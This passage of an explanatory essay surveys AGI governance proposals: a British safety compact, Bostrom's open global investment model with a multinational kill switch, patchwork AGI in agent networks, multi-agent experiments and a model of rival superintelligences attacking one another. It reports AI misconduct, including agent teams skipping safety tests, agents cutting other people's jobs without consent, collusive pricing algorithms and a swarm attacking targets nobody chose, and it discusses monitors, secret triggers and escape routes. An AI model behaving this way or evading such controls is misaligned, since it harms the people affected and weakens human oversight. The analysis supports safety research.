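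The plan is better than a purely American monopoly because it replaces the danger of one country's dictatorship with the smaller danger that several governments collude or that one of them captures the project. Whether it is also better than several regulated companies depends on how likely a rapid intelligence explosion is, because the main thing those companies would lack is the ability to pause during one.

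### The Manchester Compact

In November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for something much less ambitious, a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must be used for good purposes and kept from bad actors.

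The Compact would be an agreement on rules, with no shared laboratory, equity or votes. It wouldn't change how many developers there are or who owns their models. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, according to a transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Inspectors with that access could also help a joint project later, because its treaty would require someone to check what large training runs produce. But the Compact doesn't aim at a monopoly, so a company that slowed down to fix a problem could still lose its lead to another.

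Agreeing on rules is easier than agreeing on a shared project, but it can still be hard. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September all the G20's members, including the United States and China, backed an American-led approach that prefers existing regulators to new ones. The accompanying objectives, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026), are voluntary. Burnham's proposal faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements within the British government, according to a Politico analysis summarised in Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also plans to seek international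 agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Slow negotiations could therefore delay binding rules in Britain too.

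## Companies owned by investors around the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which private companies build AGI, and people and governments around the world buy shares in them. This needs much less agreement than a joint project, which requires several governments to agree on a treaty before anyone has AGI. It would spread ownership without necessarily spreading development, because the companies could all be American, and there could even be only one. Bostrom thinks the present system is already a rough version of the model. He isn't strongly convinced that it is the best option, but he wants people to compare it with more radical plans, especially nationalisation.

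### The five parts

The first part is wide international shareholding. Individuals, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) could all buy shares. So could rival powers, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit everyone would also own a good portion.

The second is protection against expropriation. The US government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also make seizure harder by keeping some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad. Bostrom also suggests a kill switch, in which several countries each regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which run only while enough messages arrive. If nine countries had keys and the data centres needed four messages, the data centres would stop once any six countries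 withheld their messages.

The third part is stronger corporate governance, such as a board that meets more often and can independently check what the company does. The company could also be a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The fourth is a government framework for responsible development. The host government could set safety standards, vet staff, ban a product or halt the development of more advanced models. Ordinary regulation would be too slow in a fast takeoff, so Bostrom suggests officials might work inside the company or meet its leaders regularly. The last part is further international agreements, such as arms control, wherever governments can reach them.

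Bostrom calls the version with one company OGI-1 and the version with N companies OGI-N. Either can work because people can buy shares in one company as easily as in ten. In OGI-1, governments would help the chosen company get ahead, for example by restricting its rivals' access to chips and letting it buy them. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two, because the better choice depends on whether competition or the ability to pause matters more.

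### Sharing returns and sharing votes

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and AGI raises its value to $100 trillion. Residents of one country, Xland, own 60% of the shares, and residents of another, Yland, own 0.1%.

| | Xland | Yland |
|---|---|---|
| Value of shares before | $600 billion | $1 billion |
| Value of shares after | $60 trillion | $100 billion |
| Gain | $59.4 trillion | $99 billion |
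| Population | 300 million | 50 million |
| Average gain per person | $198,000 | $1,980 |

Every dollar invested earns the same return, but Xland gains 600 times as much as Yland. The averages also hide large differences within each country, because most of the gain goes to the people who own the most shares.

Votes are different, because a majority decides everything. With one vote per share, Xland's residents could win every vote if they voted together, and Yland's holding would make no difference. But a company can also give some shares more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten and Class C shares have 1,000. If Yland's shares were Class C and all the others were Class A, Yland's share of the votes would be

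(0.1 × 1,000) / (0.1 × 1,000 + 99.9 × 1) = 50.03%

Yland would then control the company, although its gain would still be only $99 billion. Bostrom would ideally like both returns and votes to be widely spread. He suggests that anyone could buy Class A shares, while the stronger classes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Some Class C shares could go to founders.

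Neither kind of share gives its owner a right to use the AI. If the host government banned exports, Yland's residents could be $99 billion richer from their shares and still have no access to the AI.

### Compared with government projects

Bostrom compares his model with government projects like the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat.

| Model | Who could own a stake | Who would accept it | What it would need |
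|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Anyone with money to invest, including foreign governments | Probably today's AI companies and their investors | Mostly existing company law and private money |
| Manhattan Project | One country | AI companies might resist, and rival countries would have no stake | Massive public spending |
| CERN | Member countries | AI companies might resist, but other great powers might prefer it | A treaty, massive public spending and a way to keep secrets with an international staff |
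| Intelsat | Member governments, roughly in proportion to their investment | Foreign members might avoid American tax on their profits, but AI companies would get only contract work | A treaty and public money |

Without further government measures, none of the four would stop other countries from building their own AGI. Bostrom doesn't expect owning shares to make China give up its own projects, but he thinks it might make them slightly less urgent.

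His argument about inclusiveness uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. It is about 0.89 for the world's wealth and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for shares. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. By this measure, share ownership is less unequal than even an equal split among Americans would be.

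The real difference is probably smaller, because the lower figure covers shares in all the world's companies, and any one company has far fewer owners. But a national project might also be less democratic than the comparison implies. Only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman didn't learn of it until he became president.

Bostrom also thinks property rights might be more dependable than promises between governments. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but Congress ended this cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law. The US Constitution, by contrast, requires the government to compensate owners if it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts.

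Existing institutions have another advantage if AGI is only a few years away. Governments might need years to negotiate a treaty and set up a new organisation, whereas stock exchanges, company law and courts already exist. This is a good argument for wide shareholding but a weaker one for the whole model, because binding promises against seizure, kill switches and international agreements would also take time. If AGI came soon, it might be developed by today's companies with more shareholders but few of the other protections.

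### Objections

**Most people own no shares.** Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but thinks they would probably have even less under an American government project or a company with only private investors. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf, and taxes on the profits could pay for public services. This is a reasonable answer for a country with a large sovereign wealth fund, but a government that struggles to pay for schools would find it much harder to buy a useful stake.

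A commenter on LessWrong objected to the fortunes that founders and early investors would make. The commenter had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because of the danger from AI. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating the gains of people who followed the existing rules, but that governments could raise taxes on extremely large fortunes.

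**The host government can still take the company.** Bostrom admits that no law can withstand strong enough political pressure. He relies partly on politicians and business leaders who own shares, since they would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Compensation protects shareholders only partly, because American courts normally base it on the property's value at the time of seizure. If Washington seized the company in the example just before its value rose, Yland's residents might get $1 billion for shares that would soon have been worth $100 billion. Compensation can also come very late. The US military seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in the 1870s, and the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million in 1980.

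A government can also control a company without touching its shares, as Washington did with its export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

**Shareholders may want the company to move fast.** Bostrom answers this only indirectly. He notes that American law lets directors consider more than immediate profit, and that shareholders have to live in the world the company's products create. The company and the host government could also each stop a dangerous project, whereas a government running its own project would need only its own approval.

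These restraints may be weak when companies compete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing for its stock market listing to mean that it won't slow down on its own and will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Wide ownership could make this worse. Another reader on LessWrong pointed out that investors in a leading AI company lose money if they campaign for rules that lower its value. The politicians whose shares give them a reason to oppose nationalisation would have a similar reason to oppose a limit on how fast AI is developed. Investors who own shares in every leading company would gain less when one overtakes another, which would help a little, but they might still want all of them to go faster.

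**Governments may bar foreign owners on security grounds.** American officials can already block a foreign investor from taking control of a company, and sometimes from buying a large minority stake. In the defence industry, they can also limit foreign owners' votes and access to information. Bostrom accepts that countries on poor terms with Washington might need special permission to invest. The easiest compromise would be to let foreigners earn returns without voting rights. That would spread the wealth, but it would deny foreigners the say in AGI development that is supposed to make rival powers less hostile.

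One reader also doubted that the model could work in China, where investors' rights are weaker. Bostrom replied that this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. That is fair, but the model may then be practical mainly for American companies.

### Who could buy shares in 2026

When Bostrom was writing in mid-2025, the public could buy shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and in Meta, but not in OpenAI or Anthropic. Two more developers have since gone public: SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in June 2026, and Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion in November (Lim 2026, *Anthropic's listing draws massive interest from S'pore retail investors*). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, when it was valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), but in September its chief executive ruled out listing in 2026 (Ma 2026, *Sam Altman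 confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

Anthropic's IPO was fairly open to small foreign investors. Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO* describes an offer to individuals in Britain, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Australian Retail Offer for Planned Nasdaq IPO Amid AI Scrutiny* (2026) describes one in Australia. On one Singapore trading platform, Anthropic accounted for about a quarter of all trades in American shares on its first day of trading. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, was already one of the company's largest investors and planned to keep its stake, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026).

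But the $81.3 billion of shares sold made up only about 5% of the company, which was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*, reported that individuals might get up to a fifth of those shares, or about 1% of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports that Amazon owned 14.6% and Google 13.4% after the sale. Anyone with shares in either company, perhaps through a pension fund, therefore has a small indirect stake in Anthropic.

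Votes are much more concentrated. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. That share belongs to a company that the seven founders control. Amazon's and Google's shares normally have no votes. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects most of the board, although Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the public's shares can never have more than 49.9% of the votes, however many there are. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

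This weakens Bostrom's comparison with nationalisation. Suppose the other 49.9% of the votes were spread as unequally as the world's shares, with a Gini coefficient of 0.91. The coefficient for all the votes would be

1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91) = 0.955

That is almost the same as the 0.96 for a nationalised project in which every American had an equal say. It also understates the founders' power, because 50.1% of the votes is enough to win.

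Small investors also bought in late, after Anthropic's value had risen about 1,500-fold since the $1 billion round that the LessWrong reader turned down. Early investors' returns were lower than that because the company issued new shares along the way. For those who invested in November 2026 to see even a hundredfold rise, the company would have to be worth $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year.

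## General intelligence spread across many AI agents

Bostrom's model spreads out the ownership of AI companies, but AGI itself could also be spread out. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general capability may first appear in a network of AI agents (systems that use tools and take a series of steps towards a goal), none of which is generally capable alone. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, call such a network patchwork AGI. They think it is plausible enough to plan for, and that it needs its own safeguards because most alignment methods assume a single model that its developer can test before release.

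A patchwork might have no winner in the usual sense, because AGI could come about without any one laboratory building it.

### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) had already proposed a similar picture, called Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler expected advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited task and then stops. He thought researchers were wrong to imagine it as one machine with its own goals. A translation service might contain a great deal of knowledge about law and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

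The collection becomes general when it includes services that develop new ones. If no existing service can do a task, these services design, train and test one that can. AI research is made up of tasks, so services could also speed up the development of better services. This could produce an intelligence explosion without the self-rewriting machine that Yudkowsky imagined.

Drexler also suggested how such a collection might find the right service for each task. It could describe tasks and services as lists of numbers (vectors) and choose the service that points in the most similar direction:

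similarity = (t · s) / (|t| × |s|)

Suppose the first number measures how much law a task involves and the second how much translation. A contract that needs translating might be (3, 4). A legal translator at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, while a general translator at (0, 5) scores 0.8, so the legal translator gets the contract. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers, and by 2019 a computer could find a hundred close matches among ten million vectors in milliseconds.

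### How agents would combine

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of four agents producing a financial report. Agent A takes the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results into a summary. The group can produce the report even if none of the agents could alone. The agents might all run on the same underlying model and differ only in their tools and the software that guides them.

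Agents from different companies also need a common way to find one another and hand off tasks. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate with each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents.

Prices would do much of the sorting, because the best models are too expensive for most work. Suppose a small agent charges $0.10 for a task and succeeds 70% of the time, while a leading model charges $2 and always succeeds. If it costs $0.20 to check the small agent's answer, trying it first costs on average

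0.10 + 0.20 + 0.3 × 2 = $0.90

That is less than half the price of going straight to the leading model. But if checking costs $1.50, the average rises to $2.20 and the small agent is a waste of money. A market of cheap specialists therefore depends on cheap checking and easy handovers. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse as long as agents are difficult to use. If standard protocols remove most of that difficulty, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

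### Recognising a patchwork AGI

A patchwork of AI agents can't be tested before release the way a company can test a single model, because it forms as agents built by different people start to work together. Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general intelligence. They would track the hardest tasks that groups can do and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They would also look for "intelligence cores", stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

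These signs might never identify a particular day when general intelligence emerged. Skills could accumulate over years, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring trends as well as setting thresholds. Capability could also jump when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the program that divides work among the agents, even if none of the agents has changed. The network might also include people. If the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as laboratory measurements, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

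Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, models how a division of labour might arise without a manager. Pairs of agents repeatedly choose whether to go or defer. If both go, each loses 1, and if both defer, each gets 3. If one goes and the other defers, they get 6 and 2. Agents that settle into opposite roles average 4, while agents that choose independently get 2.5 in equilibrium. Roles take hold once

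persistence of identity × cognitive capacity × clarity of signals × strength of conventions > 1

New roles appear one after another or in a sudden avalanche, depending on the conventions. Puelma Touzel finds that patterns in the agents' earlier behaviour could reveal which to expect. The model shows how a sudden jump could happen, but its agents are too simple to give much idea of how likely one is.

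### Why aligning each agent is not enough

A group of agents can cause harm even if each does what its user wants. Economists have found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by observing the market, without communicating. In a long chain of agents, one might collect faulty data, another base a calculation on it and a third act on the result, and it would be hard to decide which agent was responsible for any harm.

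Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards, in the hope that one layer will catch what another misses. One is the design of the market in which agents trade. The market would have only limited, monitored connections to the internet and the financial system. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity suddenly surged. Before taking on a high-stakes job, an agent would pay a deposit that it would lose for misbehaving. (If overseers caught 20% of cheating, a $1,000 deposit would deter only cheating worth less than $200.)

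Another layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resisting manipulation and stopping when told to. A third is monitoring by people and software, with some triggers kept secret so that agents can't stay just below them. The last is law, including liability, insurance, international standards, and measures to stop any one group of agents from gathering too much computing power.

Tomašev and colleagues think that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can see messages and payments more easily than a model's internal reasoning. But the market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, and every outside connection is a possible escape route. People couldn't check millions of transactions. Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents would lose business unless customers paid more for certified ones. I think getting everyone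 to use such a market is a larger problem, since the swarm in the Hugging Face incident, for example, wasn't in one.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 a group of about 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

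OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company's staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents ran on an unreleased model, could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and exchanged messages within their groups. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.

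Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. When a better version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. The agents finished the proof about 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into a form a computer could check. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

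The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they probably spent most of their time working separately. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would have needed about 41 years to produce that much.

The run is good evidence that a large group can do in days what one agent couldn't do in a useful amount of time. It is weaker evidence for a patchwork AGI, because the agents were copies of one model rather than specialists with different skills. They also didn't organise themselves through a market; Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. It is also unclear whether the problem needed 10,000 agents, given how far the 100 working on the Euler equations got.

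### Teams that check less

Two studies from late 2026 tested how groups of agents behave when their goals conflict. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split the work into eight parts, and the coders couldn't message one another. The researchers repeated the comparison with five Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

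In one task the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but these goals were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 a patient, while the cost limit allowed treatment for only 14.

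The teams put much more weight on saving money than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for the two weakest models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

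Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. The researchers then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the basic team remained after allowing for these three behaviours:

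| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught than by the basic team | Advantage left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

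The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change anyone's work. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the task, seems to have worked differently, by making each coder more cautious. Using both was the most reliable remedy. Group chats and peer reviews didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

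These estimates come from comparing runs, so they don't prove that the three behaviours caused the gap. On the news task, the behaviours clearly explained the gap for only one model. The safety lead is more convincing evidence, because the researchers changed who was responsible and the results improved.

### One agent for everyone or one each

Srinivasan and colleagues' agents at least worked for the same client. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different person but had to share something. They compared these teams with a single coordinator serving everyone, using up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios. The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings were:

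| What people shared | What the score measures | One coordinator | One agent each, able to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, compared with the best possible plan | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

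In the computing task, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs overnight than their budget allowed. Larger teams often did very little. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent. Teams that did this usually had higher total scores, but the people whose jobs they cut were worse off.

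In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in only 47% to 67% of cases did it have the request in view when it ordered. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed attempts and blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block.

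Other fixes let teams beat the coordinator. In the computing task, adding a leader with instructions to rank jobs by value was enough for groups of four and eight. At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking raised Opus 5's teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. The gap therefore came more from how the teams were organised than from what the agents could do. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that a shared workspace may not have a leader or this kind of guidance.

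A coordinator also has power over the people it serves, because it decides whose jobs run and whose wait. The coordinator in the experiment had no owner with separate interests, but a company that supplied a coordinator for a whole industry would have interests of its own.

### Single models and the case for a patchwork

Tomašev and colleagues based their case partly on the limits of individual models. They wrote that in 2025 no model came close to the full range of human abilities, and that most couldn't reliably do software tasks that take a person three hours.

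Those premises are out of date. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, one agent built the entire sepsis program, and did it more safely than nine agents. GPT-6 Astra's 17 hours of work on the Navier–Stokes proof, possibly by many copies at once, would have taken a person far more than three hours. One current model can now also write the financial report by itself, given search, a document reader and a way to run code. A company might still split the job among four agents to save time or money.

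Drexler's report has aged in a similar way. He thought it would be surprising if one network design turned out to be best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating French. Developers have since built general models that handle images, languages and computer code together, so a single model can provide many of the services he described.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still argue that groups of specialists have a mathematical advantage. Leaving out constants, they estimate the errors as

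one general model: N^(−1/D)

K specialists: K × N^(−1/d)

N is the number of training examples, D is the number of dimensions (roughly, independent features) in the whole problem, and d is the number in the hardest speciality. With 100 million examples, 20 dimensions overall, and ten specialists facing at most four dimensions each, the general model's error is about 0.40 and the specialists' is 0.10. But this comparison assumes that every task reaches the right specialist and that a general model can't learn to separate the tasks itself. Large models seem to learn this to some extent, so the comparison is probably too favourable to specialists. Paliskara and colleagues cite research in which one agent often matched a group of agents running on the same model, and other research in which coordination made agents less accurate on tasks done in sequence.

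The argument from cost has held up better, because a cheap agent is still good enough for a lot of routine work. So has the broader claim that a group can do things its members can't. But it now looks more likely that general capability will appear first in individual models, and that companies will then extend it by running thousands of copies.

### Many agents, one owner

A system can be spread across many agents and still be controlled by one organization. The Navier–Stokes run had about 10,000 agents, but OpenAI owned the model, paid for the computing and chose the problems. Its staff could reassign the agents or replace the model they ran on.

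A market in which thousands of firms own agents would look much more independent. Its independence would depend on who supplies the models and who runs the market:

| Arrangement | Owners of agents | Developers of models | Who could stop all the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run | One | One | OpenAI |
| Market built on one company's model | Thousands | One | The developer, or its government |
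| Market with many companies' models | Thousands | Many | Possibly the market's operator |

The June 2026 export controls were a small example of the second arrangement. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, any agent running on them lost its model, no matter who owned the agent.

Even with many developers, the operator of the market could have a lot of power. It would decide which agents may trade, and its orchestrator could send work to the operator's own agents first. Puelma Touzel concludes that the operator determines in advance which paths to collective AGI remain possible, because it controls how agents recognise and signal to one another. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture the central machinery their safeguards need and turn it against everyone else.

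Drexler noted in 2019 that his model was compatible with either centralised or decentralised development, and that faster progress could lead to strong centralisation. The same is true of patchwork AGI. Having many agents does not by itself prevent a single winner. Preventing one requires independent owners, with models and computing power that no single company or government can switch off.

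## Spreading powerful AI widely, and whether many systems are safer than one

Having many independent owners with their own models and chips could prevent a single winner, but it would also put powerful AI into more hands. In the draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humanity would probably still be safer with many superintelligent systems than with one. The paper considers systems that seek power and act on their own. It leaves aside the possibility of avoiding the problem by never building such systems or by learning to detect and disable them.

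### A one-in-ten chance of alignment

Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can take humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people could survive in the second case as long as a "critical mass" of the systems were aligned. Even if too few were aligned, people might keep some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do.

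With 20 systems whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one is aligned is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

If 20 AI systems each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 88%, and the chance that all 20 are is 0.1²⁰, which is practically zero. Having 20 systems instead of one therefore raises humanity's chances of survival from 10% to 88% if one aligned system can protect everyone from the other 19, but lowers those chances to almost zero if one misaligned system is enough to destroy everyone.

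The critical mass could also be somewhere in between. These are the chances of reaching it:

| Share of systems that must be aligned | 1 system | 20 systems | 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 10% | 88% | 98% |
| At least 15% | 10% | 32% | 7% |
| At least 25% | 10% | 4% | Under 0.01% |
| All | 10% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

As the number of systems grows, the share that are aligned settles near 10%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count this in favour of having many systems. They are right if the critical mass of aligned systems is below 10%, but if it is higher, a large population will almost certainly fall short and a single system has better odds.

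The answer also depends on the assumed 10% chance that each system is aligned. Let q be the probability that one aligned defender is enough, with one misaligned attacker being enough otherwise. Then 20 systems are safer than one if 0.88q is more than 0.10, which requires q to exceed about 11%. If each system instead has a 95% chance of being aligned, 20 systems are almost certain to include an aligned one, but there is only a 36% chance that they are all aligned, and q has to exceed 92%. People who are pessimistic about alignment therefore have more reason than optimists to favor many systems, unless the pessimists also expect attackers to win. Scher, who wanted fewer AGI projects, did expect attackers to win.

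All these figures assume that the systems fail independently. If all 20 always fail together, the chance of a good outcome is 10%, the same as with one system. If they run on four different base models, and systems with the same base model always fail together, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Shared flaws lower the chance of a good outcome if one defender is enough, but raise it if one attacker is enough, because they make it more likely that all 20 systems are aligned.

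Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that many systems might fight long, futile wars that kill human bystanders. They accept that a one-time gamble on a single system might be safer if such wars were likely enough.

### How long a rival has to defend itself

Most of *The Polarity Problem* is about which outcome is more likely. In its basic model, the first AI attacks its rival as soon as it can, and the rival tries to complete a defence before then. The result is a single winner if

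attack time < lag + defence time

Whether a second AI can defend itself against the first depends partly on its lag, or how far behind it is. If the first AI needs 30 days to prepare an attack and the second needs three to prepare a defence, a rival ten days behind would be ready on day 13 and survive. A rival three months behind, roughly the lag of the best open-weight model in December 2026, would be far too late. If the attack took only six days to prepare, both of these rivals would lose.

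The length of the takeoff doesn't appear in this condition because both systems go through it, so it cancels out. Bostrom argued that a takeoff that speeds up near the end would turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in capability. That gap makes no difference in the basic model, because a finished defence works against any attacker, however capable. This is hard to believe when a superintelligence attacks a system barely past the human level, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that later models could make success depend on relative capability.

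When the systems in the model can choose whether to attack, the leader usually does, unless it would lose a lot by failing. A system has more reason to defend itself if it doesn't know whether it is ahead, or if it has several rivals, because it would have to beat them all. For example, a system with an independent 80% chance of beating each of five rivals has only a 33% chance of beating all five.

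Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making attackers lose more when an attack fails, keeping AI systems uncertain about their rivals' capabilities, and giving defenders a head start through software that finds and fixes security flaws automatically. They are less sure about encouraging more AGI projects, which would shorten the lag but make it harder for humanity to decide against building such systems or to catch a dangerous one.

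The advice about uncertainty depends on the assumption that AI systems won't bargain. Political scientists often find that better information prevents wars, because each side can see roughly how a war would end and settle on those terms. If AI systems could make agreements and keep them, secrecy might do more harm than good.

### Checks, coalitions and second attempts

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised technology, gives different reasons for wanting many systems. It lists the dangers of putting one organisation in charge of AGI: attackers would have a single target, the organisation would lack outside scrutiny, the most ruthless people would compete to run it, and rival powers might strike first if they saw a takeover coming. The first two dangers also apply to a merged Western project. The post claims that people have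 neglected the possibility that a world with many systems would be safer overall, but it doesn't claim that such a world would be.

One of its examples is seL4, the core of an operating system in which each component can use only the memory and functions it has explicit permission to use. An intruder who takes over one component gains little control over the rest, and this isolation has been mathematically proven. The design is a good model for limiting damage, but a company with a monopoly on AGI could use it too. A reader commenting under the post suggests a benefit that does require several systems. People might be too weak to control any superintelligence but strong enough to decide a contest between two evenly matched ones by joining the better side.

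Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, relies mainly on history, arguing that some of the last century's worst catastrophes came from concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. Naam concludes that anyone who wants a single, perfectly designed AI must provide extremely strong evidence that AI is unlike earlier technologies. A reader replied by imagining a world with a diverse range of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That is a fair reply, because governments have worked hard to keep those weapons from spreading. The evidence about runaway AI also now includes a real case, the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm attacked targets nobody had chosen, though that is a long way from a takeover.

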